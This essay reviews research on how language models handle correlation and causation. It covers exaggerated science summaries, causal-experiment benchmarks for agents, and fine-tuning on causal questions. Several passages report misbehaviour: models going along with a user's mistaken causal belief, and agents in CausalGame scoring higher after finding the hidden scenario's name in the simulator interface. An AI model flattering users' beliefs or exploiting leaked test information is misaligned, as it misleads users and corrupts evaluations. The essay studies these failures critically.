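A summary can match a paper's text and still misrepresent the evidence. *Narrative License*, a page from the Computational Social Science Lab at the University of Pennsylvania, contrasts two reports of a study of 80 undergraduates. In one, students who used social media more had slightly higher anxiety scores. In the other, social media use causes anxiety and explains the rise in mental illness among the young. If a paper contains the second version, a model that repeats it has summarised the paper faithfully and passed on its mistake. Anyone grading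 summaries has to decide whether to compare them with the text or with the design of the study.

### Headlines about absurd correlations

The first tests of this kind used models from 2024. In *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2024) took 100 abstracts from the website Spurious Correlations. The site collects strong but meaningless correlations, such as that between UFO sightings in Utah and patents granted in the United States. They told each model to act as an honest journalist and write a catchy headline, then sorted the headlines by hand. They counted "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power" as causal, along with headlines that softened a causal claim with "may" or "might".

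In a follow-up with 1,000 abstracts, Carro and colleagues added a second role, that of a senior researcher announcing the findings on a university website. The table gives the share of headlines that made a causal claim, hedged or not:

| Model | As a journalist | As a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.4% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.9% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 12.9% |

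For comparison, an earlier study found that 22% of press releases written by people exaggerated a correlation into a cause. The comparison is loose because those press releases were about real research.

Some of the abstracts included the sentence "correlation does not imply causation", but it made little difference to the headlines. Claude wrote purely correlational headlines for 85.7% of the abstracts with this warning and 84.1% of those with no cue either way. Causal wording in the abstract lowered the figure to 71.7%. GPT-4o-mini, writing as a journalist, produced slightly more causal headlines when the abstract contained the warning than when it contained causal wording.

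In a second version of the prompt, the smaller study had the user introduce the abstract with the mistaken claim that an experiment had uncovered an unexpected causal relationship. All three models then wrote more causal headlines. GPT-4o-mini had the largest reported increase, at 17%, while Claude still made fewer causal claims than the other two had made without the false belief. Carro and colleagues call this sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with what its user believes. The Pennsylvania lab reports the same tendency in summaries, where a model may describe the same paper differently to users with different attitudes.

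The smaller study's comparison is flawed because both prompts, including the supposedly neutral one, described the findings as "the results of a recent scientific experiment", although the abstracts reported observational data. An experiment would have justified a causal headline, so both prompts gave the models a misleading cue. The subject matter is also a problem, because a headline about a meme blowing up wind power is a pun that few readers would believe, and asking for a catchy headline about a ridiculous finding encourages the models to joke. Summaries of ordinary research are a better test.

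The follow-up also included a superstition task that shows how easily a grader can confuse prediction with causation. Each prompt stated a belief, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, followed by two testimonies. In the first, the bad luck began before the mirror broke, and in the second it had a more ordinary explanation. The model had to rate from 0 to 100 how likely the bad luck was, given the broken mirror. GPT-4o-mini's average was 57, Claude's 27 and Gemini's 14, and the researchers treated any number above 0 as an illusion of causality. But the question is about prediction, the first rung of the ladder of causation. Some people who break mirrors have bad luck for other reasons, so 0 is not the right answer.

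### Causal language in published research

Researchers themselves often overstate causation. In a paper published in Nature Human Behaviour in August 2026, Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania measured how often this happens. They collected 194,631 social science articles that relied on cross-sectional data, which are gathered at a single point in time with no randomisation and no record of what came first. According to the news site Silicon Canals, the team left out designs that can support causal claims under stated assumptions, such as instrumental variables.

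Of these articles, 46.3% used causal language about their own results in the title or abstract. The rate was about 20% from 1980 to 2000 and had passed 60% by 2024. In that year it ranged from 46% in sociology to 84% in business research. The rate was higher in more prestigious journals, at 54.4% in those above the median rank and 43.3% in those below it.

These figures come from a classifier trained on GPT-4o labels, which the researchers had checked against expert coders. The classifier probably missed some causal claims, which would make the true rate slightly higher. But two of the researchers read a sample from prestigious venues and found that only 68% of the articles were strictly cross-sectional, so some of the causal language there may have been justified. Neither problem is likely to explain a threefold rise.

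The paper opens with an example of why the wording matters. Observational data from the Nurses' Health Study linked oestrogen therapy after the menopause to a lower risk of heart disease. Randomised trials later found the opposite, with benefits only for younger women.

### What people and GPT-4.1 wrote after reading the same abstracts

Isch and colleagues then gave 1,105 American adults with at least a bachelor's degree one of 28 real abstracts from leading journals. Some people read the original with its causal wording, and others read a version rewritten in terms of association. A third group read the original with a note explaining that the study was cross-sectional and could not establish causality on its own. A fourth group got the note and some critical feedback labelled as coming from an AI. (The remaining 218 people stated their beliefs before and after reading, and the abstract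 changed those beliefs only slightly.)

When the researchers asked directly whether the study provided causal evidence, all three changes made people less likely to agree. The note lowered agreement by 0.4 and the rewording by 0.3. These figures use the standardised scale that the Marginal Revolution blog post *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* reproduces from the paper's abstract. On average, people still agreed that the study provided causal evidence.

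The researchers also asked people to summarise the study in their own words, which is closer to the unprompted test. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, summarised the same material. These are the shares of summaries that made a causal claim:

| What the reader saw | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| Original with the note | 64.2% | 41.7% |
| Original with the note and feedback | 59.4% | 30.3% |
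| Abstract reworded as association | 49.6% | 89.8% |

Isch and colleagues warn against using the two experiments to rank people against machines. The differences within each column are more informative. Rewording the abstract helped people most, while the note alone had no statistically significant effect. GPT-4.1 showed the reverse pattern, making far fewer causal claims when it got the note, even with the causal wording still there. When the researchers removed the causal wording and added no note, GPT-4.1 put a causal claim back into nine summaries out of ten.

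So GPT-4.1 was not simply copying the abstract. It could use a statement about the study's design, but it seldom took the design into account without one. However, the note supplied the conclusion as well as the design. A failure counts as a lapse if it disappears after a cue that adds no information. Because the note added information, this result does not show that GPT-4.1's failure was a lapse rather than a lack of knowledge.

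People also often failed the unprompted test, and half of them wrote a causal summary of a text that made no causal claim. The researchers also asked directly whether changing the first variable would change the second, and none of the three changes had a detectable effect on those answers. That need not be inconsistent, since a person may think a study is weak evidence and still believe its conclusion for other reasons.

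### Asking five models for simplicity or for caution

In a further experiment, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek Chat-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each summarised 100 articles under four prompts, and a new classifier detected unhedged causal claims. Every model made such claims more often than the abstracts did when given either of two ordinary requests, one for plain language at an eighth-grade reading level and the other for the real-world significance of the findings. Some summaries dropped a hedge, and others presented an association in the article as causal.

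A prompt that explicitly asked for caution lowered the average to 5.0%. The Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse*, a news release from the researchers' own institution, notes that some prompts led to fewer overstatements than the abstracts contained.

GPT-4.1 was the exception, according to the paper's main text, although a figure caption reports a reduction for all the models. The exception cannot have been very large. If the average over five models with equal numbers of articles was 5.0%, GPT-4.1's rate of unhedged causal claims was at most 25%, and it would have been that high only if the other four models made none.

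Giving the models full articles instead of abstracts made no detectable difference under any prompt. Full articles usually describe the methods and limitations at length, which could help a model that checks the design, but they also contain many more causal statements. Of the 69,580 articles whose full text the researchers could examine, 81.8% had at least one.

### Overgeneralisation, where asking for accuracy did not help

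An earlier study seems to contradict the result about caution. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models and compared them with the original texts. They counted a summary as overgeneralised if it made a broader claim than the original in any of three ways:

- It dropped the limits on who the result applied to, turning a finding about the participants into one about a whole category of people.
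- It changed the past tense to the present, so that "was effective" became "is effective".
- It turned a description into a recommendation.

This error is broader than causal overstatement, and the two only partly overlap. One abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". The study counts this as a change of tense, but the summary also turned an association into a cause. In another case, the drug dulaglutide had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 called it an effective and safe treatment for such patients. Its summary omits the dose and the duration, but the comparison with a placebo supports the causal claim.

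The researchers tried a simple request for a summary, a request to work step by step, and a request for accuracy. The last told models to "stay faithful to the source material" and "not introduce any inaccuracies", according to Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns*. The request to work step by step made no significant difference overall. The request for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26).

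Doubled odds are less dramatic than they sound when the rate is already high. Six models summarised the same 100 medical abstracts, of which 20% contained a broad conclusion to begin with:

| Model | Broad conclusions, simple request | Broad conclusions, request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
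| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

The average rose from about 53% to 64%. DeepSeek accounted for more than half of the rise, and Claude also improved. The newest of the ten models are from early 2025, so the rates are out of date.

Comparing models with experts gives a firmer result. In summaries of 100 full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as for NEJM Journal Watch. Specialists write the Journal Watch summaries for other specialists, so these summaries are probably more careful than most science writing.

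Grawitch points out in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that the study treats the abstract's wording as the standard, so any broadening counts as an error. Peters and Chin-Yee say they did not judge whether the broader claims were warranted. Some of those claims must have been, since drug trials are run to learn about future patients.

### Why the two instructions had different effects

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest an "ironic rebound", as when people think of a pink elephant because someone told them not to. They present this as untested, and there are simpler explanations.

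The most important difference is that a request for caution tells a model to weaken its claims, which is what Isch and colleagues measured, while a request for accuracy names no particular mistake. A model can treat "the treatment is effective" as an accurate report of a trial in which the treatment was effective, so the instruction gives it nothing to change. Okumura's reminder named the issue, and it succeeded where the request for accuracy failed.

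The two measures also treat hedges differently. "The treatment may be effective" is hedged, so it would not count as an unhedged causal claim. Peters and Chin-Yee would still count it as broad, because it is in the present tense and does not limit who it applies to. They report that many of the overgeneralised summaries contained words like "may" and "suggests", so a request for caution might have done little to improve the summaries' scores.

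Asking a model for a faithful summary could even preserve a causal error. If an abstract wrongly states that social media causes anxiety, a faithful summary will repeat the claim. That summary would be wrong by the standard Isch and colleagues used, which was what a cross-sectional design can support.

Length may help explain why the request for accuracy backfired. Peters and Chin-Yee coded a summary as broad if it contained even one broad conclusion, and longer summaries have more room for one. If the request led models to include more detail, the share of summaries coded as broad could rise without individual sentences becoming broader. Their analysis accounted for the randomness setting, the prompt and the test run, but not length.

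All five models in the caution experiment are also newer than any in the other study. Running both instructions on the same models and scoring the results both ways would separate these explanations, but neither study did this.

### Habit or failure to assess the evidence

Models may make these unprompted mistakes because they learn from scientific papers, which often describe correlational findings in causal language. By 2024, most of the cross-sectional papers in the Pennsylvania sample did so. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, Chin-Yee similarly says that models may inherit broad claims from their training texts.

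Language models may in turn be changing how researchers write. *SciZoom* (2026) compared abstracts from machine-learning conferences before and after language models came into wide use. Hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per thousand words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" hardly changed. The decline is consistent with models removing hedges as they help people write, but concluding from the timing alone that they caused it would be the post hoc fallacy. Language models also cannot have started the rise in causal language in the social sciences, which began about twenty years before anyone used them to write papers.

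Models' causal wording is better explained by a habit of writing as people usually write in the genre the user requests than by a habit of copying the source's wording. Copying cannot fully explain it because GPT-4.1 wrote causal summaries of reworded abstracts. Peters makes the same point about his own study, in which many originals had no overgeneralisation until a model summarised them. Popular science uses more causal language than abstracts do, and plain-language prompts did produce more causal claims. Fine-tuning may strengthen the habit of following the genre if the people who rate answers prefer confident ones, as Peters and Chin-Yee suspect.

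The other explanation is that models fail to assess the evidence. They may be unable to tell which conclusions a study design can support, or they may be able to but not check. Not checking is compatible with the habit, since a writer who does not check will fall back on the usual phrasing.

The success of the cautionary prompt shows that a short instruction can override the models' default habit of overstating findings, and that most of these models can stop without being told what is wrong with a particular study. It is much weaker evidence that they assess the evidence in each study. As in Okumura's business cases, caution was meant to be right every time, so a model could reach a low rate of overstatement by writing "is associated with" in every summary. The experiment included no randomised trials that would have exposed this.

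*Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) gives better evidence that models can tell well-supported claims from overstated ones. It tested them on spin in medical abstracts, meaning wording that makes a treatment look better than its results justify. When asked about spin in cancer research, models detected it accurately, which they could not have done by hedging equally about every abstract. Yet spin influenced the models' reading of trial results more than it influenced clinicians' reading, and the models repeated it when they rewrote abstracts in plain language. Together with GPT-5.2's success in rejecting unsound causal claims while accepting most sound ones, this makes it more likely that newer models can assess the evidence but don't do so when they summarise.

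Developers could make caution the default by adding an instruction to every request. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend this method for keeping reports of results in the past tense. Developers would need to test the instruction on randomised trials to learn whether it also makes readers doubt findings that deserve a causal headline.

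## Whether models run the experiments that would reveal a cause

An agent that runs its own experiments can add a control group, which a model summarising someone else's survey cannot do. Suppose the agent gets the 4,800 half-hours of crowing and sunrise, with the columns relabelled X and Y, and can also make X happen. No number of extra rows would show whether X causes Y, but a handful of interventions can. The agent makes X happen in ten half-hours picked at random. If X is the rooster's crow, there is an 81% chance that Y never follows, because the sun rises in only one half-hour out of 48. If X is a press of the faulty switch, Y should follow about five times, and there is only one chance in a thousand that it never does. Silencing the rooster for a few mornings would also work, since the sun would rise anyway.

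Choosing an experiment that would reveal a cause is the fullest application of the distinction between correlation and causation. The model has to recognize that the existing data don't establish the cause, decide which variable to set and to what value, keep other changes from interfering, and judge whether the result could be due to chance.

### Repairing systems with misleading names

In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models a series of production systems, such as greenhouses, data centres and hospital wards, that were failing and needed repair. A hidden structural causal model determines what happens in each system, or "world". Each language model reads a report on the lost output and a list of about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. Some controls, called levers, act on the hidden cause. Others relieve a symptom, do harm or do nothing.

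The names and ranges are realistic, but the researchers assigned the causal roles at random, so knowing about greenhouses doesn't reveal which control matters. The agent can run 15 experiments. It can measure 400 units as they currently run, or set any combination of controls on 400 fresh units, and it can write programs to analyse the results.

In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at 12.1 pulses a day when 25.6 would be best. The shortfall causes a hidden nutrient problem, which damages the leaves and lowers the yield. Three treatments relieve the leaf damage without removing its cause. Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with yield only because of a hidden difference between planting cohorts. Correcting the irrigation raises a typical unit's yield from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre per week.

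A fix passes if it recovers at least 90% of the best known fix's improvement, which in this greenhouse means a yield of about 1,005 grams. The agent must also explain the failure by naming a signal that marks the hidden cause, the signals that correlate misleadingly with the output, and the direction each lever works in. Chen and colleagues accept a world only if both the fix and the explanation pass.

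The worlds come in nine causal structures. The table gives the share of worlds in which each model found a working fix, whether or not it could explain it:

| Structure | What defeats a fix based on correlations alone | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded chain | A signal looks like a cause because of a confounder | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Selection | A filter keeps some units out of the record | 56% | 50% | 58% |
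| Confounded reversal | The correlation has the opposite sign to the effect | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| Instrument only | Only one setting reaches the hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
| Surrogate trap | One control improves the reported output but not the true one | 78% | 72% | 72% |
| Dose window | The best dose lies between two bad ones | 72% | 61% | 37% |
| Synergy pair | Two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
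| Competing causes | Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| Hidden subtype | A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another, and there is a second cause | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 come from one run on 540 worlds. The figures for the GPT models come from three runs on 54 worlds, or 18 attempts per structure, so only large differences between structures are very informative for those models.

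### When the correlation points the wrong way

The confounded-reversal worlds come closest to the rooster problem, because an agent that trusts the record will do the opposite of what is needed. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a greenhouse has 400 beds, half of which have an undetected root disease. The staff see that some beds are doing badly and give most of them extra feed. Ten more units of feed raise a bed's yield by 100, and the disease lowers it by 300.

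| | Low feed (10) | High feed (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy beds | 160 beds, yield 700 | 40 beds, yield 800 |
| Diseased beds | 40 beds, yield 400 | 160 beds, yield 500 |
| Average in the record | 640 | 560 |
| Average if every bed gets this feed | 550 | 650 |

The agent can't see the disease, so it can use only the third row. Beds with more feed yield 80 less on average, which suggests cutting the feed. But giving every bed the low amount lowers the greenhouse's average yield from 600 to 550, while giving every bed the high amount raises it to 650. One batch of fresh beds at the high setting would reveal this, but the agent has to be willing to try more feed even though the record seems to rule it out.

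Across all structures, Claude Opus 5.5 changed a true lever in isolation in 59% of its first-run investigations, but it tested every lever in the helpful direction in only 44%. The two GPT-6 models did so in almost 90% of theirs. Chen and colleagues point out that the correlation can point the wrong way in confounded and selected worlds.

### Where the investigations stopped

GPT-6 Astra's answers passed both checks in 43% of worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol's in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5's in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%. Because the hidden model can grade every setting an agent tries, the researchers could also trace how far each investigation got. These are the percentages for six of the models in their first runs:

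| Model | Tested a true lever alone | Also in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67 | 63 | 33 | 33 | 11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 59 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

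The GPT-6 models usually found the right lever. When they failed, they most often lacked a second control or the right dose.

Agents that had tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time. In most worlds, though, they could do this by choosing the setting with the best measured output, without understanding the cause. Agents gave a correct causal account for only 55% of the working fixes.

No model fixed more than 6% of the worlds with two independent causes, and for GPT-6 Astra, 6% is one success in 18 attempts. Agents rarely recommended fixes for both causes. In three of the hidden-subtype worlds, Claude Opus 5.5 worked out exactly which subgroup to treat but left out the fix for the other cause. Agents may see the output improve after the first repair and assume they have finished, but the study did not test this.

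### When someone else has posed the causal question

In a second part of ACED, the agent answers yes-or-no questions that name the relationship to check, such as whether changing one variable affects another. It can request observational or experimental samples and must answer within four turns. Nine of 17 models scored 96% or higher with at least one of the three agent designs that could request data. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96% to 100% on these questions, although it almost never repaired a system.

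The GPT-6 models were the best at repairs but scored only 62% to 94% on the ready-made yes-or-no questions, depending on the agent design. That doesn't fit the conclusion that models can interpret experiments but can't choose them. The two tasks also differ in other ways, since the yes-or-no questions involve no hidden variables and guessing gets about half of them right. Still, the contrast shows that a high score on ready-made questions is a poor predictor of whether a model can investigate a problem by itself.

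### Correlation as a guide to what to test

A simple program without a language model fixed nearly as many worlds as the best agent. It works as follows:

1. Measure one batch of units as they currently run.
2. Rank every control by how strongly its level correlates with the output.
3. Test the top three, setting each both higher and lower.
4. Search for the best dose of the one or two that helped most.

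This program fixed 51% of the 54 worlds, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra. On all 540 worlds, it fixed 52.8%, compared with 36.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. Setting controls at random fixed only 13% of the 54 worlds, so the ranking made a large difference.

The program would also solve the greenhouse example. It would shortlist feed because feed correlates with yield, and the correlation's wrong sign wouldn't matter because the program tests both directions. Correlation is not causation, so an agent still has to run the test, but it can use correlations to decide what to test. An agent that ignored them would waste most of its 15 experiments.

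The comparison somewhat favours the program, which kept all its data in memory, while the agents had to rely on notes or write code to look up earlier results. The program also never fixed a world with competing causes or a hidden subtype, and it was poor at stating the mechanism. Still, its success means that a working fix is not by itself evidence of causal reasoning. Acceptance is the better measure for the rooster test because it requires an explanation of the failure.

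### Causal reasoning, search or memory

Chen and colleagues caution that their trace records which steps an investigation reached but not why it stopped. A failure could come from causal reasoning, statistics or search, and separating these would take further controlled experiments. In some worlds the search alone is hard. With 25 controls there are 300 possible pairs, so an agent with 15 experiments can't find a synergy pair by trying them all. It could run out of experiments even if it understood that correlation is not causation.

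Some models also did better with more memory. In the standard setup, the agent sees only its latest result and the notes it wrote on the previous turn. When the researchers supplied the full history instead, GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rose from 41% in its first run to 56%, and Qwen3.8-27B's rose from 4% to 19%. The share of worlds Claude Opus 5.5 fixed rose by 13 percentage points, but it explained hardly any more of them. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 did not clearly benefit.

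Doubling the budget to 30 experiments raised Claude Opus 5.5's acceptance from 17% to 30%, so at least some of the failures in the standard setup did not come from misunderstanding the principle. However, this increase is only moderately larger than the noise. GPT-6.1 Sol's acceptance was 43%, 22% and 31% in three runs on the same worlds.

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) describes a way to separate some of these explanations. Agents disturb a synthetic regulatory network, diagnose a hidden fault and design a repair. The researchers work out which experiments could distinguish the competing causes and compare them with the ones the agent ran. This helps separate agents that never ran a decisive experiment from agents that ran one and ignored the result.

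### Holding everything else fixed

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests whether models use controls without being prompted to. An agent must find the direct causes of an outcome among variables named with random strings. It has a budget for observations and experiments, and an experiment uses more of the budget than an observation does.

Finding direct causes takes more than a simple intervention. Suppose a rooster's crow wakes the farmer, who then lets the hens out. Silencing the rooster keeps the hens in, which shows that the crow causes them to get out, but not that it does so indirectly. To discover that, an experimenter has to hold the farmer's waking fixed, say with an alarm clock, and vary only the crowing. The hens then come out whether or not the rooster crows.

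Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 data from experiments that changed one variable and held the others fixed, and it identified exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 problems. When the experiments let the other variables respond, it did so in 9. When six models had to choose their own experiments on the same 15 problems, two ran about ten controlled experiments per problem and the other four ran at most one.

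When given a written five-step procedure, three models that had run no controlled experiments averaged between 2.7 and 4.5 per problem, and found exactly the right causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of cases. GPT-6 Astra, which ran controlled experiments without being told to, got 100%. The three models' change is roughly what one would expect if they knew how to use a control but didn't think of it. But the procedure also told them what to do, so they may not have known the method beforehand.

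An agent that leaves out this kind of control, but changes one variable and sees the outcome change, has still found a real cause, even if it wrongly calls the cause direct. Its error is therefore also different from the rooster mistake.

Liu and colleagues attribute 94.4% of the classified errors in their linear problems to experimental design rather than inference, but that count ignores what agents could have learned from the observational data they collected. These problems have no hidden confounders, so a standard statistical adjustment of observational data can also reveal the direct causes. When the researchers ran that adjustment on the agents' own data and counted the results as evidence the agents had, the share of errors due to design fell to 31.3%. The agents had often collected enough evidence but not analysed it. Most of the errors came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is not among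 the strongest models in the study.

*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) found that experiments did not reliably help two models from earlier in 2026 recover causal graphs with four to seven variables. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got an F1 score of 36.1 out of 100 for the arrows in its graphs from observation alone, and 31.7 when it could also intervene. GPT-5.4 scored about 23 either way, no better than random graphs. The PC algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 42.7. The study had only 48 problems, and its authors describe it as a calibration of the benchmark.

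In a side experiment, two models received only a table of correlations, a warning that correlation does not imply causation, and an instruction to leave uncertain arrows without a direction. Both left every arrow undirected. They followed the instruction, but some patterns of correlation, such as those produced by a collider, can reveal a direction.

### Good predictions and wrong causes

An agent can also get the right answer without finding the cause. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to predict the resonance frequency of a fictional crystal after studying others that obey the same hidden equations. In systems with six variables, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of cases from observations alone, but its F1 score for the causal graph was only 0.47. When it could also intervene, its accuracy on the frequency fell to 80%, while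 its score for the graph rose to 0.80.

The agents also stopped too soon, typically leaving about half of their interventions unused. Those that failed often submitted a theory that contradicted their own data. Making GPT-5-mini check its theory against the data before answering raised its accuracy on four-variable systems from 48% to 60%.

Selection makes experimental results harder to interpret. In *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent designs drones and can inspect the damage only on those that return. In some versions, a working antenna gives off signals that attract the enemy, so most of the returning drones have broken antennas. Strengthening the antenna makes the drones easier to detect, although it seems the obvious response to the damage.

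Claude Opus 4.5, the best of 30 models, averaged a survival rate of 68%. The best possible designs reach 78% to 85%, and random ones reach about 52%. Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned credit for causal reasoning. Removing the selection bias raised the agents' average survival rate by 8.7 percentage points, which suggests that the bias had misled them. In early runs, some agents found the name of the hidden scenario in the simulator's interface, and their survival rates were much higher until the researchers removed the name.

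Noise probably explains part of the shortfall. An agent that uses all 200 of its test drones and all ten of its batches has about 20 drones per batch. If the true survival rate is 70%, a batch of 20 will often show anything from 60% to 80%. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 weakened the antenna to the right level, saw 70% of the drones survive, and then strengthened it again before submitting the design. It may have misunderstood the antenna, or it may have been reacting to a chance difference between batches.

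The models tested in the game are all older than the leading ones in ACED, where the newer models fixed at least half of the worlds with a filtered record. Those worlds are easier than the game in one respect, because agents can get around the filter by comparing interventions.

### Experiments in AI research

Claude Opus 5.5 passed both of ACED's checks in only 17% of worlds, yet it did better than human experts at choosing experiments in AI research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 experts eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model or expert decided which experiments to run, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful AI chip.

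The main measure compares the computing time that a model and the best expert on each problem took to reach the same score. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

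The two results are compatible because success on the two tasks depends on different things. In TasteVal, a model can use what it has read about training neural networks, while ACED is designed so that background knowledge doesn't help. TasteVal also gives a quick and reliable score after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld that score on four problems, the efficiency of two older Claude models fell by about half, but with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant.

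More importantly for the rooster test, a TasteVal researcher hardly ever has to choose between a correlation and an experiment, because every attempt is an intervention. The researcher changes the training recipe, runs it and looks at the score. The result is good evidence that models can search efficiently for something that works, but much weaker evidence about whether they would notice that a record they were given was confounded.

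Models that run experiments can still credit a change with an improvement it did not cause. The strongest human researchers first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then disregarded any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it often could not distinguish a better recipe from a lucky run.

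## Whether training gives models a causal rule that transfers

Fine-tuning a model on causal problems usually raises its score on similar problems. The model may have learned a causal rule or only how the test's questions are written. To find out, testers have to change the questions so that the rule still gives the right answer but the surface pattern does not. The models fine-tuned on Corr2Cause in 2023 did badly on such a check, and one lost 62 points when the variables' letters changed. Later studies have used stricter checks and better training data.

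### Similar questions with opposite answers

Wang, Zhu and Li (2026), in *CausalFlip*, wrote pairs of questions that ask about the same three events and look alike but have opposite answers. Two of the pairs work like this:

| Events | Does the first cause the second, during the third? | Does the third cause the other two? |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella sales, traffic jams, monsoon season | No | Yes |
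| Typing practice, typing speed, city budget week | Yes | No |

One question from each pair goes into the training set and the other into the test set. Suppose a model learns in training that the monsoon causes umbrella sales and traffic jams. The test then asks whether umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon. A model that copies the answer to the most similar training question wrongly answers "yes". The form of the question doesn't help either, because the answer to each form is "yes" for half of the triples and "no" for the other half. Other pairs use chains and colliders.

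The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, in three ways. One version learned only the answers. Another also learned to write a line of reasoning first, for example that no causal path leads from X to Y. The last began with the same reasoning, but the training gradually stopped scoring the model on it, starting with the earliest words. These are the percentages of correct answers on 1,000 test questions of each kind:

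| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 61.2 | 62.9 |
| Answers only | 52.4 | 63.9 | 65.5 |
| With reasoning | 89.2 | 69.0 | 85.6 |
| With reasoning, gradually unscored | 90.0 | 75.7 | 84.9 |

Training on answers alone achieved almost nothing, while both kinds of training with reasoning still worked after the flip. But when the researchers put the same unrelated passage before the reasoning in every training example, accuracy fell by an average of 16 points with ordinary reasoning and 9 points with the gradual method.

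Models given answer-only training seem to have learned very little. Wang and colleagues conclude that this training makes models match questions by meaning, but a model that did so consistently would get nearly every test question wrong, and these models scored at or above chance.

The success of the reasoning versions is also open to doubt. The sample reasoning for confounder pairs includes the line that no causal path leads from X to Y. If that line accompanied the training question about the monsoon, the training data already contained the answer to the test question about umbrellas and traffic. The model could also tell the two rows of the table apart just by how related the topics are, since a city's budget has nothing to do with typing. The experiment rules out copying the nearest question, but it doesn't show that a model can judge the causes of events it has not seen in training.

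### The patterns behind large gains on CLadder

A program generates CLadder's questions, so testers can always produce new ones. In an October 2026 case study, Clarke and colleagues showed that new questions are not enough if they have the same patterns as the old ones. They fine-tuned four open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on published CLadder questions and tested them on newly generated ones. During training, they scored only the yes-or-no answer and included no reasoning.

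Before training, the models got between 52% and 64% right. All four were above 80% after 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000. They improved at about the same rate despite their very different sizes, so the researchers suspected the models were learning something simple. A random forest that used only surface features had already reached 87%.

The researchers read the program's code to find the source of the patterns. In the questions labelled easy, each story's causal effects always have the same sign, so a model that recognises the story often doesn't need the numbers. In the questions labelled hard, the program reverses all the signs, which is just as easy to learn. For the questions about selection by a common effect, the program calculates a correlation and prints it in the question, but the official answer depends only on whether the question contains a "not".

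One of the patterns they list is weaker evidence against the models. When two variables are connected only through a common effect, neither affects the other, so "no effect" is always the correct answer when asked whether one affects the other. A model that gives this answer because it recognises the structure has applied the right causal rule.

On CounterBench, the models scored about 50% before fine-tuning and between 59% and 72% after fine-tuning on 4,000 CLadder examples, so some of what they learned transferred. But the random forest scored 79%, so the transfer may consist of patterns that the two benchmarks share.

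### Training data with fewer shortcuts

In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove such patterns before training. Their program, UniCo, produced 66,603 training questions of 18 types, six for each rung of the ladder of causation. It presents most types as symbols, as computer code and as a story. Each numerical question gives the causal graph and the probabilities needed to answer it, and the program calculates the exact answer. UniCo also shuffles the variables' labels so that their order doesn't reveal which variable causes which. That clue may have misled the models trained on Corr2Cause.

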